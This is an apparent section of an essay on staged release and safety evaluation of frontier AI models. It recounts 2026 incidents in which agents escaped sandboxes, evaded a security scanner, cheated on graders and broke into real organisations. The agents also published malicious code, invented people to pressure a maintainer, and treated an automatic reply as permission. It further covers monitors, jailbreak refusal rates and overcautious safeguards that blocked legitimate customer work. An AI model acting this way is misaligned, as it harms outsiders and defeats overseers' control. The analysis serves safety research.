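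According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further tests confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI then released the model broadly but limited its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to offer them to more defenders later. OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work than it ultimately wanted, and planned to adjust them after launch. The general release was therefore partly a test of the false-alarm rate, and customers were harmed when the safeguards stopped their legitimate tasks.

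The definition of "Critical" was fixed in advance, but the condition for release was much looser. OpenAI had to judge that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Among other figures, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At that refusal rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses separate programs, called classifiers, to detect and block dangerous activity, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

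### Gates that stopped a model

OpenAI paused a model during limited internal use after it misbehaved in ways that the company's earlier tests had not captured, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The model could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

In one task, the model was instructed to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's public rules required participants to post to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. The leak of this technique for training small models did little damage, but it could not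 be undone.

In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A security scanner blocked it, so it found a way around the scanner, and its reasoning recorded that this was the purpose. OpenAI's controls had checked actions one at a time, and each step could look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can stop it. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of these was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on the machine. It did no damage because it timed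 out, so the low rating seems partly due to luck.

The gate still worked as intended. A small group found the problem, and OpenAI could stop the trial at once and changed the system before trying again. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker, because OpenAI tested the safeguards on the same incidents that had prompted them. The Toronto team faced this problem when it corrected its kidney model, and it ran a second trial on new cases. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to that second trial was restoring internal access. When OpenAI published its account, several weeks had passed since then without a serious circumvention.

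OpenAI stopped another model much closer to launch. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* attributes the decision to doubts about whether existing safeguards would be enough for future models. Because a company has an incentive to pass its own product, a cancelled launch is better evidence that its release checks work than a completed launch would be.

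Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on general release in mid-November. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said it had added stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. Those safeguards address misuse by customers, but the reported problem with GPT-6.1 was the model's own behavior.

### Tests that reached real systems

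The most serious failures of 2026 came from tests that developers run before release. To measure how dangerous a model could be, testers gave AI agents hacking exercises and removed some of the safeguards that protect customers. Containing the agents then depended largely on the trial boundary.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the worst case. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet and each other. They used a shared service for installing software to exchange messages and reach the internet. In July, while looking for help with their exercises, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took credentials and limited private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. Some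 agents declined to take part.

The exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of those the agents discussed in their messages. Most agents had already obtained the correct answer to their exercise by cheating. Some had read public documents suggesting that the grader would also check how they found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

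OpenAI also had several chances to stop the trial. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff rebuilt the shared service. They then let the evaluations resume without understanding what the agents had been doing, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs.

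OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of models in most of its internal programming work, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had treated evaluation as the safer setting, although the agents there had fewer safeguards and were instructed to attack things.

METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, also investigated. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the break-in but excludes both the warnings in May and the following week, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

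OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its models had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment.

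Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, its reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but the model continued. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early on, its reasoning described this as wrong if done on the real internet, but the model then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

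Here, models behaved worse because they mistook real systems for a test. Researchers usually worry about evaluation awareness because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. More realistic exercises give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, but they also make it harder for the model to notice when it has moved from the test to real systems.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident a few days later. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, and AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer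 refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

These counts don't give a reliable failure rate for either model. One agent left public notes and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. OpenAI explains that the instructions named the simulated networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. But AISI had not told the agents to leave the rest of the internet alone, and no technical control limited them to downloading tools. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

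| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended boundary | No internet, and no contact between agents | No internet | Internet for downloading tools, attacks only on simulated networks |
| What went wrong | Agents broke through the controls | A misconfiguration left the internet connected | Nothing blocked attacks on real targets |
| First known crossing | May | April | 25 July |
| When the operator understood it | 20 July | 24 July | 28 July |
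| How the operator found out | A security alert, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure | A review of old records | A security alert |

By the time AISI's agents began acting outside the exercise, OpenAI had disclosed its incident and Anthropic had suspended its cyber evaluations. Anthropic had also discovered what Mythos 5 had done, but did not publish this until 30 July. A rule requiring testers to warn each other privately within a day might have led AISI to cut off its agents' internet access in time.

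### The same behaviour in a closed simulation

AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with no route to real targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, with its cyber classifiers off, Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. As in July, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, but this time the developers were simulated.

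Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet.

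In July, AISI had to end every run as soon as it understood what was happening. In a simulation, it could let each attack finish, change the instructions and try again. This let it measure the behaviour far more precisely than in the live test, without putting anyone outside at risk.

The 29.2% is not a forecast of what Astra would do in real use. According to AISI, the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation. The figure also depends on how the simulated people behaved. Punto Informatico describes a simulated reviewer who was deceived into approving the malicious code, whereas the human maintainer in July refused it. A more suspicious simulated reviewer would have lowered the share of completed attacks without any change in the model.

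OpenAI's own test had ranked Astra and Sol in the opposite order. OpenAI added decoy targets to the hardest ExploitGym exercises, so that a model could attack a decoy instead of solving the exercise. Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI had based this test on the Hugging Face attack, while AISI's simulation resembled its own July incident. Astra may have learned to avoid the first kind of misconduct but not the second. Under a release gate that used only OpenAI's test, Astra would have appeared to be a clear improvement. AISI concluded that past incidents are valuable for designing tests, but that the problem of finding failures no earlier model has shown is still unsolved.

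### Testing the boundary before the trial

The boundary of such a trial is a critical system too, so operators need to test it before they put a capable model inside. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents combined flaws that nobody knew about. A boundary's success in containing one model is weak evidence that it will contain the next, because a more persistent model may keep searching for flaws after the earlier one would have stopped.

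More exposure also works against the boundary. If each run has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one of 1,000 runs does so is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If one of 1,000 AI agents finds a way past the trial's boundary and can leave messages for the others, the other 999 may be able to use the same route. In an ambulance trial, adding calls gives the city more evidence while the harm from each error stays about the same. But in a trial of hacking agents, each extra run is another chance for an agent to get past the boundary, and a single success may affect people outside the trial.

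An operator could begin with a simple script that tries every connection from inside the sandbox. Such a script would probably have exposed Anthropic's open internet link in minutes. The operator could then place decoys just outside the permitted area and check that touching one sets off an alarm. Next, a separate team could use capable agents to attack the boundary while the outer network is physically disconnected. The operator should repeat these checks whenever it changes the model or its tools, and should also practise shutting everything down.

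Some of this work began before July. In March, AISI published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of sandboxes. In April, it reported that an agent in a sandbox on its research platform had identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet through its tools. It then reviewed each workload separately before restarting it, which caused considerable delays. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Half an hour may still be too long, since Mythos 5's malicious package was online for only about an hour and ran on 15 systems.

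Configuration errors will keep happening, so a trial's boundary has to tolerate some of them. On 1 December, AISI published a test called Zero Energy, in which models attacked a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router gave the models more access than AISI had intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that every run was done without internet access. The mistake therefore made the result harder to interpret but endangered nobody.

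The result is still worrying for anyone building a sandbox. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the protected part of the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. A real company might have stopped the attack, because this network had no security staff watching it and some of its protections were off. But a sandbox that relies on ordinary network defences, with nobody watching, would be about as vulnerable as Zero Energy was.

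### Who agreed to the risk

Doctronic's patients know that they are dealing with AI and can ask for a doctor. Hugging Face, the three organisations that Anthropic's models attacked and the maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had no such choice. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its account. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had also broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal.

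Testers could make a good argument for running these evaluations to protect the public, since a developer can't design safeguards for a model without knowing what it can do. But that argument doesn't justify exposing outsiders to a risk that a disconnected network would have removed. The harm is also harder to call unforeseeable once staff have seen agents reach the internet, as OpenAI's staff had by late May.

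Operators can't get consent from everyone on the internet, but they can promise in advance to notify anyone their agents reach, pay for the investigation and repairs, and let outsiders examine the whole incident. Three days after identifying the incidents, Anthropic notified the organisations it could contact. It said it was helping them with repairs. A standing fund would give victims a firmer claim than relying on the developer's goodwill does.

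### Weights that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. A developer that publishes the weights can remove its own download link but cannot withdraw other people's copies. Publishing weights is therefore irreversible, whereas a developer can shut off access that it provides through its own servers.

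A canary release of model weights does little to limit the risk, because one recipient can pass them to everyone else. The developer also can no longer monitor use or add safeguards. It could first offer the model on its own servers, study how people try to misuse it, and then publish the weights. But users of a hosted model can't alter the weights, so this stage would not show what people could do by retraining the model.

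One alternative is to filter hazardous material out of the training data. In October, AISI reported that this had been effective in models of proteins, but that its effect might not last once someone fine-tunes the model, meaning trains it further on new data. A developer considering publishing a model should therefore test fine-tuned versions as well as the original.

Open models also limit how much time a staged release can give defenders. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If a developer gives a dangerous ability only to trusted defenders, those defenders may have less than half a year to repair their software before similar abilities are available to anyone.

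### Which abilities to try live

OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so developers have to learn from limited, monitored use. Its experience with a long-running model supports this. Staff found serious problems that earlier tests had missed while few people were using the model. Without that limited release, those problems might have appeared first among millions of customers.

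The argument for staged release is much weaker for abilities that can do great harm in a single use, because a smaller trial doesn't make each failure milder. An agent that attacks a hospital's network may do as much damage in a trial with ten users as in one with ten million. Developers should test such abilities in a closed simulation, even though the model may recognise that it is in one and they will learn less about how the model behaves in real use.

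Mozilla's work with Mythos suggests a way to use real software without a live attack. An organisation can have a model search a copy of its code on isolated computers, then repair the flaws the model finds before the code goes back into use. The flaws are real, and the owner has agreed to the test. The organisation would still need to test that the model cannot get out of those computers, as thoroughly as a developer would.
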